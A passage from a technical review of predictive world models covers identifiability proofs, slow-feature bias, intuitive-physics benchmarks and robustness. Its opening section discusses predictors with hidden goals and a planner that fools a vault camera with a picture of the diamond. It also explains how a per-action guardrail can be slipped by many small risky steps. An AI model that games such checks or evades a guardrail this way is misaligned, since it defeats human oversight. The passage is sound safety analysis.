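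However, errors in a neural network are often far from independent. A network that has failed to learn how one kind of manipulation works may miss it in every conversation. If all 10,000 errors had this one cause, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1 per cent. A hidden goal would also be a single cause of many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that such errors must still appear as departures from the correct probabilities, and they require training to include many questions about safety. That helps if the training questions resemble the ones that matter later.

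For C, they argue that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors, because no part of it rewards consequences. A large C would therefore be surprising but is still possible, since dangerous predictors might happen to share a feature that training does favour. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would show that R is large, but finding none would not show that it is small.

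LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. At most, this is true of harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden goals. More accurate predictions can also help people do harm, such as a smuggler who uses fog forecasts to avoid being seen, and the safety case explicitly excludes deliberate misuse.

### What changes when an agent uses the predictor

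A coastguard and a smuggler could use the same predictor but not the same planner, because a planner chooses actions to serve a particular goal. The planner in the robot version of V-JEPA 2, for example, picks the actions whose predicted outcome scores best. This score plays the same role as prior preferences in active inference. Once a system includes such a score, the predictor's lack of goals is little evidence about whether the whole system has them.

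A planner can go wrong even when it relies on a perfect predictor. Suppose a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a planner looks for actions after which the camera will still show the diamond. One such action is to let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The forecast of the camera's image would be correct. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, but the planner uses only the predicted image. The example comes from earlier work on getting models to report what they know, and Hubinger and colleagues use it to explain why planning directly on predictions is riskier than asking for them.

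With an imperfect predictor, planning also favors plans whose value the predictor overestimates. Suppose that 1,000 plans are equally good and that the predictor's estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 3.2 too high, and the planner chooses that plan. The more plans it considers, the larger this error becomes.

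An agent's actions also affect what data arrive next. If the predictor keeps learning from that data, its training data depend on its own outputs, and the argument from fixed data no longer fully applies. Training the agent with reinforcement learning can add another problem if it also changes the predictor's weights, because training then rewards the predictor for its effect on outcomes.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that companies want agents with goals. He suggested that, in the short term, a predictor with no goals of its own could check the actions these agents propose and block dangerous ones.

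Checking each action separately can still let a large risk build up. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1 or more, and an agent takes 100 actions that each raise the log-odds by 0.09. If the increases add up, the odds grow about 8,000-fold, for example from one in a million to nearly 1 in 120. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of a whole sequence of releases as a separate assumption. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its releases, and leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to later work.

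## When prediction provably recovers hidden variables, and what it drops

A planner can use a predictor only if the predictor tracks the variables the plan depends on, and in the orbit experiments accurate prediction did not guarantee this. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, described a class of worlds in which a simple form of latent prediction does guarantee it. They proved that the best possible encoder in these worlds recovers every hidden variable up to a rotation, so a linear probe could read off each one exactly. This is a case of linear identifiability, a guarantee that the learned representation equals the true latent variables up to a linear map.

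### Why separate snapshots are not enough

Suppose a world has two independent hidden variables, each following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted as points, its states form a round cloud. A camera scrambles the states by rotating each point around the centre by 180 degrees times its distance from the centre. This moves (0.5, 0) a quarter turn to (0, 0.5), and (1, 0) a half turn to (−1, 0). Straight lines through the centre become spirals, but every point keeps its distance from the centre, so the cloud as a whole looks the same.

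In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that if independent variables can be mixed in any nonlinear way, separate observations of the mixture do not determine which variables produced them. A learner with only those observations cannot tell the true variables from scrambled versions of them.

Knowing which observations follow each other can help a learner recover the hidden state. When the state moves 0.1, from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the scrambled point moves 0.34. Because the scrambled coordinates change faster, training a learner to find slowly changing coordinates favors undoing the scrambling.

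### A world where the hidden variables come back

In the world of the theorem, each hidden variable moves according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here z is the current value, z′ the next one, η fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every variable. If ρ is 0.9 and a variable is now 2, its next value will average 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A camera turns the hidden state into an observation and may scramble the state in any way that loses no information.

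The learner is LeJEPA, the method that prevents collapse by pushing the encoder's outputs towards a Gaussian distribution. It has as many outputs as the world has hidden variables, and training minimises

L = average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

where h(z) is the encoder's output for the state z. There is no separate predictor, so the present output in effect serves as the prediction of the next one. The Gaussian constraint gives every output a variance of 1 and keeps the outputs uncorrelated. Each output then adds 2 − 2c to the loss, where c is its correlation with its own next value. The encoder with the lowest loss is therefore the one whose outputs are most strongly correlated over time.

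Take ρ = 0.9. An output equal to z has a correlation of 0.9. For an output based on z², squaring the equation for z′ and averaging over the noise gives

average of (z′² − 1) = ρ²(z² − 1)

so its correlation is only 0.81. A product of two different hidden variables also has a correlation of 0.81, and a cubic output has 0.729. In a mixture, the linear part of one state is uncorrelated with the quadratic part of the next, so the mixture's correlation is the average of the two, weighted by variance.

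| Output | Correlation over one step | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Half linear, half quadratic | 0.855 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Any output with finite variance splits into such parts, known as Hermite polynomials. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are their shares of the variance, the correlation is

c = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

This equals ρ only if the output is linear, so any nonlinear distortion increases the loss. The best outputs are therefore weighted sums of the hidden variables, and because they must be uncorrelated with variance 1, the weights form a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so a planner that looks for the shortest path to a goal finds the same plan in the representation as in the true variables.

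The proof does not cover the predictor that most JEPAs train. A flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted representation, so the distortion would not increase the prediction error. When Klindt and colleagues added a predictor to a small test with eight hidden variables, recovery hardly changed, with an R² of about 0.99 both with and without it.

### Imperfect training

Real training stops short of the minimum. Write δ for the excess loss and ε for the distance between the outputs' covariances and the required ones. Then some rotation Q satisfies

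average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With two hidden variables, ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound on the error is 0.1225, or about 6 per cent of the variables' total variance of 2. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ and ε, the bound rises to 1.83, which guarantees almost nothing, because even a badly distorted representation has a low loss when successive states are nearly identical.

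In simulations that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 hidden variables with an R² above 0.999. With 4,096 variables the R² fell to 0.66, but raising the number of examples per training step from 256 to 1,024 restored it to 0.999. These encoders had an unusual advantage because they used the same kind of layers as the scrambling function, run in reverse, and so could undo the scrambling exactly.

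One test applied an ordinary image encoder to pictures of a simulated two-jointed robot arm. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian process, a linear probe recovered them with an R² of 0.95. In a second version, a trained controller moved the arm and often held the wrist near one of two extreme positions. With successive frames as pairs, the R² was 0.71 for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist. With frames eight steps apart, it was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. The arm and camera were the same throughout, so the loss of accuracy came from how the arm moved.

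Nobody knows the true hidden variables for photographs, so the researchers could only probe for properties that people had annotated, such as an unusually small object. The average accuracy was 0.677, where guessing gives 0.5. This was higher than the other encoders they tested, but far from exact recovery.

### Worlds that are not Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and move by adding noise to a function of their present value, only Gaussian variables carry the guarantee. Suppose a variable has density p and moves continuously with noise of constant strength K. On average, a feature φ(z) then changes at the rate

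Kφ″ + K(log p)′φ′

For the feature φ = z, this is K(log p)′. An undistorted z can be the optimal output only if z drifts back to its average at a rate proportional to its distance from that average, so K(log p)′ = −λz for some constant λ. Integrating gives log p = −λz²/(2K) plus a constant, so p is Gaussian.

For other distributions, the slowest feature still only rises or only falls as the variable increases, but it follows a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose a ball wanders at random between walls at 0 and 1. The slowest feature is cos(πx), where x is the ball's position. Moving the ball by 0.1 changes the feature by 0.05 next to a wall and by 0.31 in the middle. A learner constrained only to keep the variance of its output fixed would keep the positions in order but squeeze together those near the walls.

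Klindt and colleagues argue that many useful variables are sums of small influences and therefore roughly Gaussian, though they admit this is an argument and not evidence. The independence assumption is harder to defend for moving objects. It requires each variable's next value to depend only on its own present value, but a rolling ball's next position also depends on its velocity.

Angles and directions need different treatment, because 359 degrees lies next to 1 degree. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, September 2026) extends the theorem to some variables of this kind. In the paper, noise moves the state along a curved surface, such as a sphere, and training spreads the encoder's outputs evenly over the same surface instead of making them Gaussian. On an ordinary sphere, distortions lower the correlation even more than in the Gaussian world. If a linear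 output has a correlation of 0.9, the best nonlinear one has 0.729, compared with 0.81 in the Gaussian world.

They tested three target shapes in each of three worlds. The torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, is the right shape for two joints that can each turn full circle. The table gives the R² of a linear probe for the true variables.

| Hidden variables | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
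|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a plane | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target was best in every row, but the 0.996 is an average over only five of the ten runs. The other five averaged about 0.6, probably because the encoder had learned only one of the two angles. Developers must also know the right shape before training, which they realistically can for a robot arm but not for a street full of people.

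### Variables that stay mixed

Even where the theorem holds, each encoder output may be a mixture of the hidden variables. With two hidden variables, the encoder might give (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The distribution of the outputs doesn't reveal the mixing, because a round Gaussian distribution is the same after any rotation. A linear probe can recover the separate variables if someone supplies labelled examples, but a program that changes one output changes both variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving the knife beside it.

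Their method instead uses which observed quantities each output affects. Suppose the cup affects sensors 1 and 2, and the knife affects sensors 2 and 3. A table of these effects has four nonzero entries. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both outputs affect all three sensors, so the table has six. DSReg estimates the table from the data and rotates the representation to make it as sparse as possible. Zheng and colleagues proved that the rotation with the sparsest table recovers the individual variables, apart from their order and signs, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and certain coincidental cancellations are absent. On rendered scenes, the method did about as well as a rotation fitted using the variables' true values.

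The condition is demanding for raw pixels because a variable counts as affecting a pixel if it does so in more than a negligible share of states. If the cup and the knife can each appear anywhere in the picture, both affect every pixel, and the theorem no longer applies. The practical version of DSReg adds up effects around particular states, so it may still separate objects that are in different places in those states. All the tests so far used simulated or rendered scenes.

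### The pull towards slow features

The theorem also assumes that all the hidden variables change equally fast. Suppose one variable has a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next and another has only 0.8. The square of the slow variable then has a correlation of 0.95², or about 0.90, which is still higher than the fast variable's. An encoder with two outputs therefore gets a lower loss by outputting the slow variable and its square and dropping the fast variable. An exact Gaussian constraint would forbid this pair, because the two outputs are uncorrelated but not independent. Klindt and colleagues nonetheless report that encoders made this substitution in practice. By their theory, the substitution becomes a risk once the fastest variable changes more than twice as fast as the slowest.

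In 2022, Vlad Sobal, LeCun and colleagues observed that JEPAs tend to focus on slow features. In the lawn example, the season stays the same throughout a film, so an output that records it has a correlation of 1 and adds nothing to the loss. The season also differs between films, so that output satisfies a rule that outputs must vary. The ball's position changes from frame to frame, so an output that records it always adds to the loss.

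What prediction drops matters most when the encoder has too few outputs to represent everything in the scene. Klindt and colleagues gave encoders fewer outputs than the eight hidden variables of a simulated world. An encoder with four outputs kept about half of the information almost intact and lost the rest, instead of recording all eight variables roughly. These variables all changed at the same speed, and it is still unknown what determines which ones the encoder keeps. When speeds differ, the training loss favours keeping the slower variables.

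### Velocity and single frames

An encoder can't recover a variable that its input doesn't show, however large the encoder is. Two films may contain an identical frame of a ball, even though it is rolling left in one and right in the other. Any encoder that takes one frame at a time gives both frames the same representation. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many latent-prediction models for control use such representations as training targets. The predictor may receive several past frames, but it only has to match the representation of a single future frame, which contains no information about velocity beyond what the position implies. LeJEPA's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each observation reveals the whole hidden state.

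Linear probes of four released versions of LeWM, the latent-prediction system that had failed to model its simple tasks accurately, read positions with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98 but did no better than chance on velocities. Probes that read three successive representations also failed. The single-frame argument does not explain this, since two accurate positions show how fast something moved between them. Perhaps the errors in each position, though small, were larger than the differences between successive positions. In one of the four tasks, pushing a block, the simulator also damps motion so heavily that velocity is of little use.

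Zhang and colleagues therefore built simulations in which objects keep moving, including a pendulum. A predictor given one frame must forecast the same future for both directions of swing. With three frames, it could tell the two directions apart, so a predictor can work out velocity from earlier frames even when the representation lacks it.

This is not enough for planning. If the goal is a still picture of the pendulum standing upright, a pendulum at rest there and one swinging through at full speed match it equally well, so planning toward that picture does not favor stopping the pendulum.

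The proposed remedy adds a second set of numbers, calculated from the differences between successive representations, and trains the model to predict both sets. It was compared with a predictor limited to one frame, which had no information about velocity. In a task that required stopping at a goal, the remedy reduced the average final distance from 0.65 to 0.29 for the pendulum and from 0.49 to 0.18 for a cart balancing a pole. It did not improve planning on the block-pushing task. Encoders that take in several frames together, such as V-JEPA 2's, avoid the problem in principle.

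### How far ahead to predict

Training also sets how far ahead a model has to predict. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) studies this with a line of S positions. A network receives a position and a move of at most A steps in either direction, and must predict where the move ends. Each position has its own arbitrary code, so nothing in the input shows that position 5 is next to position 6. The network could memorise the answer for every combination of position and move.

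The networks' representations showed no clear order when the moves were short, but deep networks arranged the positions in sequence when moves could span up to half the line. The move length needed for this grew in proportion to the length of the line.

Ratzon and Barak trace the effect to a bias of deep networks towards solutions that use few independent directions. Longer moves make one such solution, adding the move to the position, explain more of the data. For positions on a ring, they calculated roughly how many dimensions the position part of the best linear fit uses:

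S³ / [(2A + 1)(S² + 2AS + S − 4A² − 4A − 1)]

On a ring of 100 positions, this gives about 19 dimensions for moves of up to 2 steps and about 2 dimensions for moves of up to 20 steps. Two dimensions are enough to specify a position on a ring.

The benefit carried over to a harder task, in which a network saw a handwritten digit and a number to add, and drew the sum. Networks trained with larger numbers were more accurate on combinations missing from their training data. In several settings, though, the representation was most orderly at an intermediate horizon, not the longest one. The networks were also given the move to apply, so these experiments are weaker evidence about models that only observe.

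A longer gap in time has a cost of its own, because correlations shrink with every step. Take two variables with correlations of 0.99 and 0.95 from one frame to the next:

| Gap in frames | Slower variable | Faster variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

At a gap of 50 frames, the faster variable looks almost like noise, so keeping it does little to improve the encoder's predictions. At a gap of one frame, both variables are easy to predict, but so are distorted versions of them. In the robot-arm recordings, pairs eight frames apart worked best, which is consistent with a tradeoff between these two problems.

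### An important variable with a small effect on the loss

A factory camera might film a red lamp that flashes for a single frame, at unpredictable times, shortly before a press comes down. For the people who work there, the lamp is the most important thing in view. An encoder output that records the lamp has almost no correlation with its own next value, so it adds about 2 to LeJEPA's loss. An output that records the brightness of the hall, which hardly changes during a shift, adds almost nothing. If the encoder has too few outputs to record everything, leaving out the lamp lowers its loss. Pixel prediction also gives the lamp little weight, because the lamp covers few pixels and is usually dark.

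A separate predictor can make the lamp worth recording, because its flash helps predict the press's movement. This works only if the encoder also records the press. If the encoder leaves out both, the targets contain no information about the press, so the flash doesn't help predict them, and the loss doesn't show that anything is missing.

In their simulated worlds, Klindt and colleagues found that encoders with lower training loss reliably recovered the hidden variables better. But those encoders had room for every variable, and every variable changed at the same speed. In the factory, the model with the lower loss may be the one that doesn't represent the lamp, so developers would have to test directly whether a model represents it.

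## What video predictors know about physics

In a violation-of-expectation test, psychologists show an infant something impossible and measure how long the infant looks, to learn what it expects of the physical world. Quanta Magazine describes one test in which a board hides a glass of water, moves towards it and keeps going as if the glass were not there. Many six-month-olds react with surprise. The method suits video predictors because it needs no language or extra training.

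Researchers test a model with two films that differ in a single event. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side, and in the other it never reappears. They measure the model's surprise as its prediction error, using the training loss of V-JEPA 2, except that the hidden part of the film is now always in the future. They average the surprise over many moments, and the model passes if the average is higher for the impossible film, so guessing gives a score of 50 per cent.

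### The first results

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) gave this test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA picked the impossible film in 98 per cent of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing pixels, did little better than networks with random weights, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

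The average scores hide large differences between physical properties. The researchers compared a smaller version of V-JEPA with untrained networks, which sometimes beat 50 per cent because some benchmarks contain visual biases. These are the properties with a clear gain on the two harder benchmarks:

| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
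| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Hidden objects still exist | InfLevel | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Hidden objects still exist | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Objects move continuously | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

There was no significant gain for collisions, solidity or constant colour on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions are too rare in the training videos, and that a model that processes only three or four seconds of video at a time misses earlier events that matter later.

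A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property, though training repeated that footage until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. Tutorial videos worked best, while short clips of hand movements and similar actions left the model almost at chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire an intuitive grasp of physics without built-in knowledge of objects, which supports the hopeful view of learning by prediction.

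The headline scores are generous, however, because for each model and property the researchers chose the number of past frames that gave the highest accuracy. They did this for every model, so the comparison between models is fair. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting throughout and got 50.7 per cent for the original V-JEPA on GRASP.

IntPhys also has a flaw. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* that its films contain traces of splicing, and that a splice detector that used no physics scored 99.8 per cent. The best model scored 70.8 per cent on a repaired version. These results don't prove that V-JEPA relied on the splices, and V-JEPA's 98 per cent score comes from the benchmark's development films. But a high score on the original films is poor evidence of physical understanding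 if a splice detector can match it.

### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Like the original, it groups films in fours. In one group, a silver ball rolling down a path either continues straight or suddenly changes direction, with or without a brick obstacle in its way. The change of direction is possible only when there is an obstacle to bounce off, and continuing straight is possible only when there isn't. A model that always assigns more surprise to the same motion is right either for the two films with the obstacle or for the two without it, but not both, so it scores 50 per cent.

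| | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| People | not reported | 96.4 |

The gap between people and models is probably wider than the table shows. People judged one film at a time, which is harder than comparing two, and each model's score is the best of several settings. Bordes and colleagues think memory partly explains the models' low scores. Camera movement alone doesn't explain them, since the models were also close to chance when the camera was fixed.

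Cosmos casts some doubt on the claim that only models that predict in latent space learn physics. It works on compressed frames, but the compression is designed to reconstruct the picture, so Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor. It did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2 on the original IntPhys. Cosmos was trained to predict future frames, whereas VideoMAEv2 was trained to fill in missing patches, so VideoMAEv2's failure may be due as much to its training task as to predicting pixels.

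Newer models still do worse than people. Villar-Corrales and colleagues trained a predictor on video and sound, and found that its IntPhys 2 score stayed close to chance as they made it larger and trained it longer. They also wrote a test, IntPhys-X, that requires both video and sound. For example, a model hears several drum strikes and must choose which of two silent videos shows the same number. On the basic tasks, their encoder averaged 65.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 65.3 per cent, while people scored between 84 and 99 per cent.

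Even a correct verdict can come from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and measured the error only there. They compared this with the usual average over the whole picture for 150 pairs of films:

| | Correct at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct over the whole picture** | 47 | 19 |
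| **Wrong over the whole picture** | 24 | 60 |

The model gave 66 correct answers by the usual test, but in 19 of them the error at the violation indicated the wrong answer. The model was a weak, early version of a V-JEPA trained on video from children's head cameras, and some of the disagreement may be noise. By the end of training the two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, though accuracy was still near chance. For a V-JEPA trained on far more video, measuring error only at the violation raised accuracy on continuous motion from about 68 to 73 per cent. Averaging error over the whole picture can therefore understate a model's physical knowledge as well as overstate it.

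### A sphere that stops or falls

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) uses the same crossing of possible and impossible events to test what V-JEPA 2's prediction error responds to.

1. A simulated sphere drops towards a small platform, which is either solid or split by a gap.
2. The model sees the first second, while the sphere is still in the air, and predicts the representation of the next three seconds.
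3. The sphere then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Its path when it stops is the same in both settings, and so is its path when it falls.
4. The researchers compare the model's one prediction with each of the two outcomes.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | possible | impossible |
| **Gap** | impossible | possible |

If the prediction error measures physical surprise, it should be higher when the sphere falls through the solid platform than when it stops there, and higher when the sphere stops over the gap than when it falls. Across 256 versions of the scene, which varied the sphere's size, colour and position and the camera's angle, the error was higher when the sphere stopped, both on the solid platform and over the gap.

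A little algebra separates the two influences. Write t for the extra error when the sphere stops instead of falling, and v for the extra error when the event is impossible. If the two simply add up, the error for the impossible film minus the error for the possible one should be

solid platform: v − t = −0.0067
gap: v + t = +0.0069

where the numbers are the measured averages. Adding the two equations gives a v of about 0.0001, too small to distinguish from zero, and subtracting them gives a t of about 0.0068. The path of the sphere thus affected the error far more than whether the path was possible. Changing the colours throughout the film did not alter this pattern.

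One explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the model predicts that a falling object will keep falling. This would make stopping surprising whatever lies underneath. It would be the kind of shortcut the sceptics describe, because it works in most videos without representing what a solid platform does.

Pairs of films also make the task easier than it would be in use. A robot or a safety monitor sees one course of events, so it needs a threshold above which an error counts as an alarm. Hristov and colleagues chose the best threshold on 24 other versions of the scene and then kept it fixed:

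| Setting | Possible films flagged (%) | Impossible films missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100 | 45.7 |
| Gap | 37.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 69 | 23.2 |

The detector gave a false alarm every time the sphere landed normally on a solid platform. It worked fairly well over the gap, and a researcher who had tested only that setting would have reported that it was useful.

This evidence comes from one preprint about one released model and one kind of simulated scene. It provides a clear counterexample that refutes the general claim that a higher error means a more serious violation of physics. It doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 lacks the relevant knowledge, or that latent prediction has to fail in this way. The model was trained to fill in hidden patches of real films, so forecasting three seconds of a computer-made scene is an unfamiliar task. The solid and split platforms also look different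 and cast different shadows. A fairer test of the method would use the same crossed design with filmed objects and several models, including some trained to forecast.

The researchers' other checks suggest that the problem extends beyond falling spheres. They made frozen versions of films of colliding and toppling objects by repeating a single frame. In about 84 per cent of short segments, a smaller V-JEPA 2 model's average error was at least as high for the frozen versions as for the original. A still film breaks no physical law, though it may itself be unusual.

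Results for LeWM, the small latent predictor for control tasks, are mixed. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but did not rise significantly when an object suddenly changed colour. Hristov and colleagues tested a subtler violation, in which the model received the wrong action for the movement it saw. In a block-pushing task, this raised LeWM's error less than a moderate colour change did. The model may therefore detect large violations reliably but fail to distinguish smaller ones from changes in appearance.

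### Whether video generators follow physical laws

Video generators such as Sora produce footage instead of scoring it, so researchers can compare the result with what really happens. A strict test of whether a generator has learned a physical law would use conditions outside its training data, such as new speeds or weights. Vafa and colleagues could control the training data in their orbit experiments, but outsiders can't do this for the leading video generators, most of which are proprietary. The best available tests use newly filmed experiments, but these involve familiar things such as falling balls and dominoes, and nobody outside the companies can say how much similar footage was in the training data.

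Physics-IQ, a benchmark from 2025, contains 66 such experiments on solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. A generator receives a picture or short clip of the set-up, usually with a description, and produces the next five seconds. A program compares the generated film with the real one on where, when and how much movement occurs, and on how closely the pixels match. The researchers filmed each experiment twice because even real experiments never repeat exactly. If the movement in a generated film overlaps the real movement by 0.3, and the two real takes overlap by 0.6, the generator scores 50% for overlap.

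The best scores are still less than half of what a second real recording of the same event would get. *Agentic Physics-Grounded Video Generation via Memory-Augmented In-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports 39.8 out of 100 for MiniMax H3 and 42.7 for Cosmos3-Super, the strongest general-purpose generator tested. The paper's system, which finds and repairs physical mistakes in generated videos, raised MiniMax H3's score to 43.6.

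Score differences as small as one point mean little. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear instructions for 69 of its 198 test films and movements unrelated to the experiment in 59. One description placed a paintbrush on a rotating platform when only the brush rotated. After they corrected these faults and changed the scoring, the ranking of six generators, including Sora 2 and Grok Imagine Video, agreed only moderately with the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.46. That corresponds to about 4 of the 15 pairs switching order.

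Video generators do better on tests that judge whether a video looks plausible. In *MMGR* (2025), a benchmark that uses an AI model as a judge, Sora 2 scored between 70 and 92 per cent on different criteria for videos of physical events and sports, and Veo 3 scored between 51 and 88 per cent. A video can get a high score even if it shows dominoes falling at the wrong speed, so these scores are weaker evidence about whether the generators follow physical laws than a comparison with a real experiment.

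*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to generators sampling from the visual patterns in their training data rather than solving for how a physical system evolves. This describes the training accurately but leaves open what a network learns in order to sample well. The small transformers that Shai and colleagues studied also learned only from the statistics of their data, yet they came to represent the hidden process that generated it. A low Physics-IQ score shows that a generator's videos are inaccurate, but researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether it lacks the physical information or fails to use it.

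### Containing physical information and being surprised by the right things

Probes find some physical information in both kinds of model. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested three video generators and several encoders on IntPhys 2. All of them scored between roughly 55 and 68 per cent, with the generators about level with the encoders. Hristov and colleagues used linear probes on films from the same benchmark:

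| Read from | Possible or impossible (%) | Which of four appearances (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.9 | 97.7 |
| VideoMAE2 | 49.2 | 95.3 |
| Simple colour and motion statistics | 50.0 | 79.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 |

V-JEPA 2 was the only one of the three that clearly did better than guessing on physics, and it did so by a small margin. On films with unaltered colours it scored 54.8 per cent, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from the score of the simple statistics.

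A stronger probe can find more information about physics in the same model. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 41 per cent on IntPhys 2, while a probe that could weigh different moments of the video against each other scored 78 per cent. Shuffling the frames cut the higher score by about 24 points, so the probe relied on the order of events. VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, reached 76 per cent with the same kind of probe. All the scores in the comparison are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a test set of about 51 videos, too few to rank the models. A probe this flexible may also have learned part of the task from its labelled examples.

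A model can represent physical information that has little influence on its prediction error. The error covers everything in the representation that the model failed to predict, so a possible event that is hard to foresee, such as a gust moving the leaves, can produce a larger error than an impossible event that continues a familiar movement. Even a model that represented the solid platform perfectly would give the wrong answer if its predictor did not use the platform to predict where the sphere goes.

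Two results fit this explanation. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that a predictor using V-JEPA 2's middle layers did better on the surprise test than one using its final layers. Information about physics may therefore be easier to use before the network prepares its final output. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found something similar with sound. In one of their tasks, a device plays a different tone for each of its coloured lights, and the model has to learn the pairings from a short film. Their predictor did use the sound, but it predicted tones that had occurred earlier, whether or not they matched the light. Both of the endings it had to choose between contained such tones, so it scored no better than chance.

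The distinction matters in practice because developers already use prediction error to pick out the more plausible of several generated videos. They could instead train a probe on examples of possible and impossible events, to use the physical information in the representation directly. People would have to label the examples, and the probe would need its own crossed test to show that it responds to the platform and not just to the sphere's movement.

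## Whether the representations hold up when conditions change

A probe that finds the ball's position in summer films is of little use if it fails on winter ones. Early research on whether self-supervised encoders are more robust to such changes gave mixed results, which Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy review in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025). One early finding was that adding a self-supervised task could make label-trained image models harder to fool. In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that label-trained convolutional networks still did best on most measures, although self-supervised ones were competitive when other conditions were equal. Those conditions are often unequal, because encoders also differ in size, data and design.

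### Snow, sketches and unusual photographs

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers that had the same design and had all learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. Some classifiers used the labels throughout training, while others first learned without them and used them only for fine-tuning. The researchers then generated new pictures and gradually applied one of 14 changes, such as adding heavy snow or turning a photograph into a pencil sketch.

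A network's score for each change is the increase in its error rate divided by the increase for AlexNet, a network from 2012, so a lower score is better. If snow raises AlexNet's error rate from 40 to 80 per cent and another network's from 20 to 40 per cent, the second network scores 0.5.

| First stage of training | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Labels | 0.926 |
| Labels, on a larger dataset | 0.722 |
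| Masked autoencoder, no labels | 0.732 |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive), no labels | 0.669 |
| DINO, no labels | 0.636 |
| Labels, with the newer DeiT-3 recipe | 0.610 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training improves robustness more than extra labelled data does. That holds for DINO and MoCo v3, but not for the masked autoencoder. DeiT-3, a network of comparable size trained on the same photographs with labels, also did better than all three self-supervised networks. Much of the apparent advantage of learning without labels may therefore come from comparing it with an outdated method of learning with labels.

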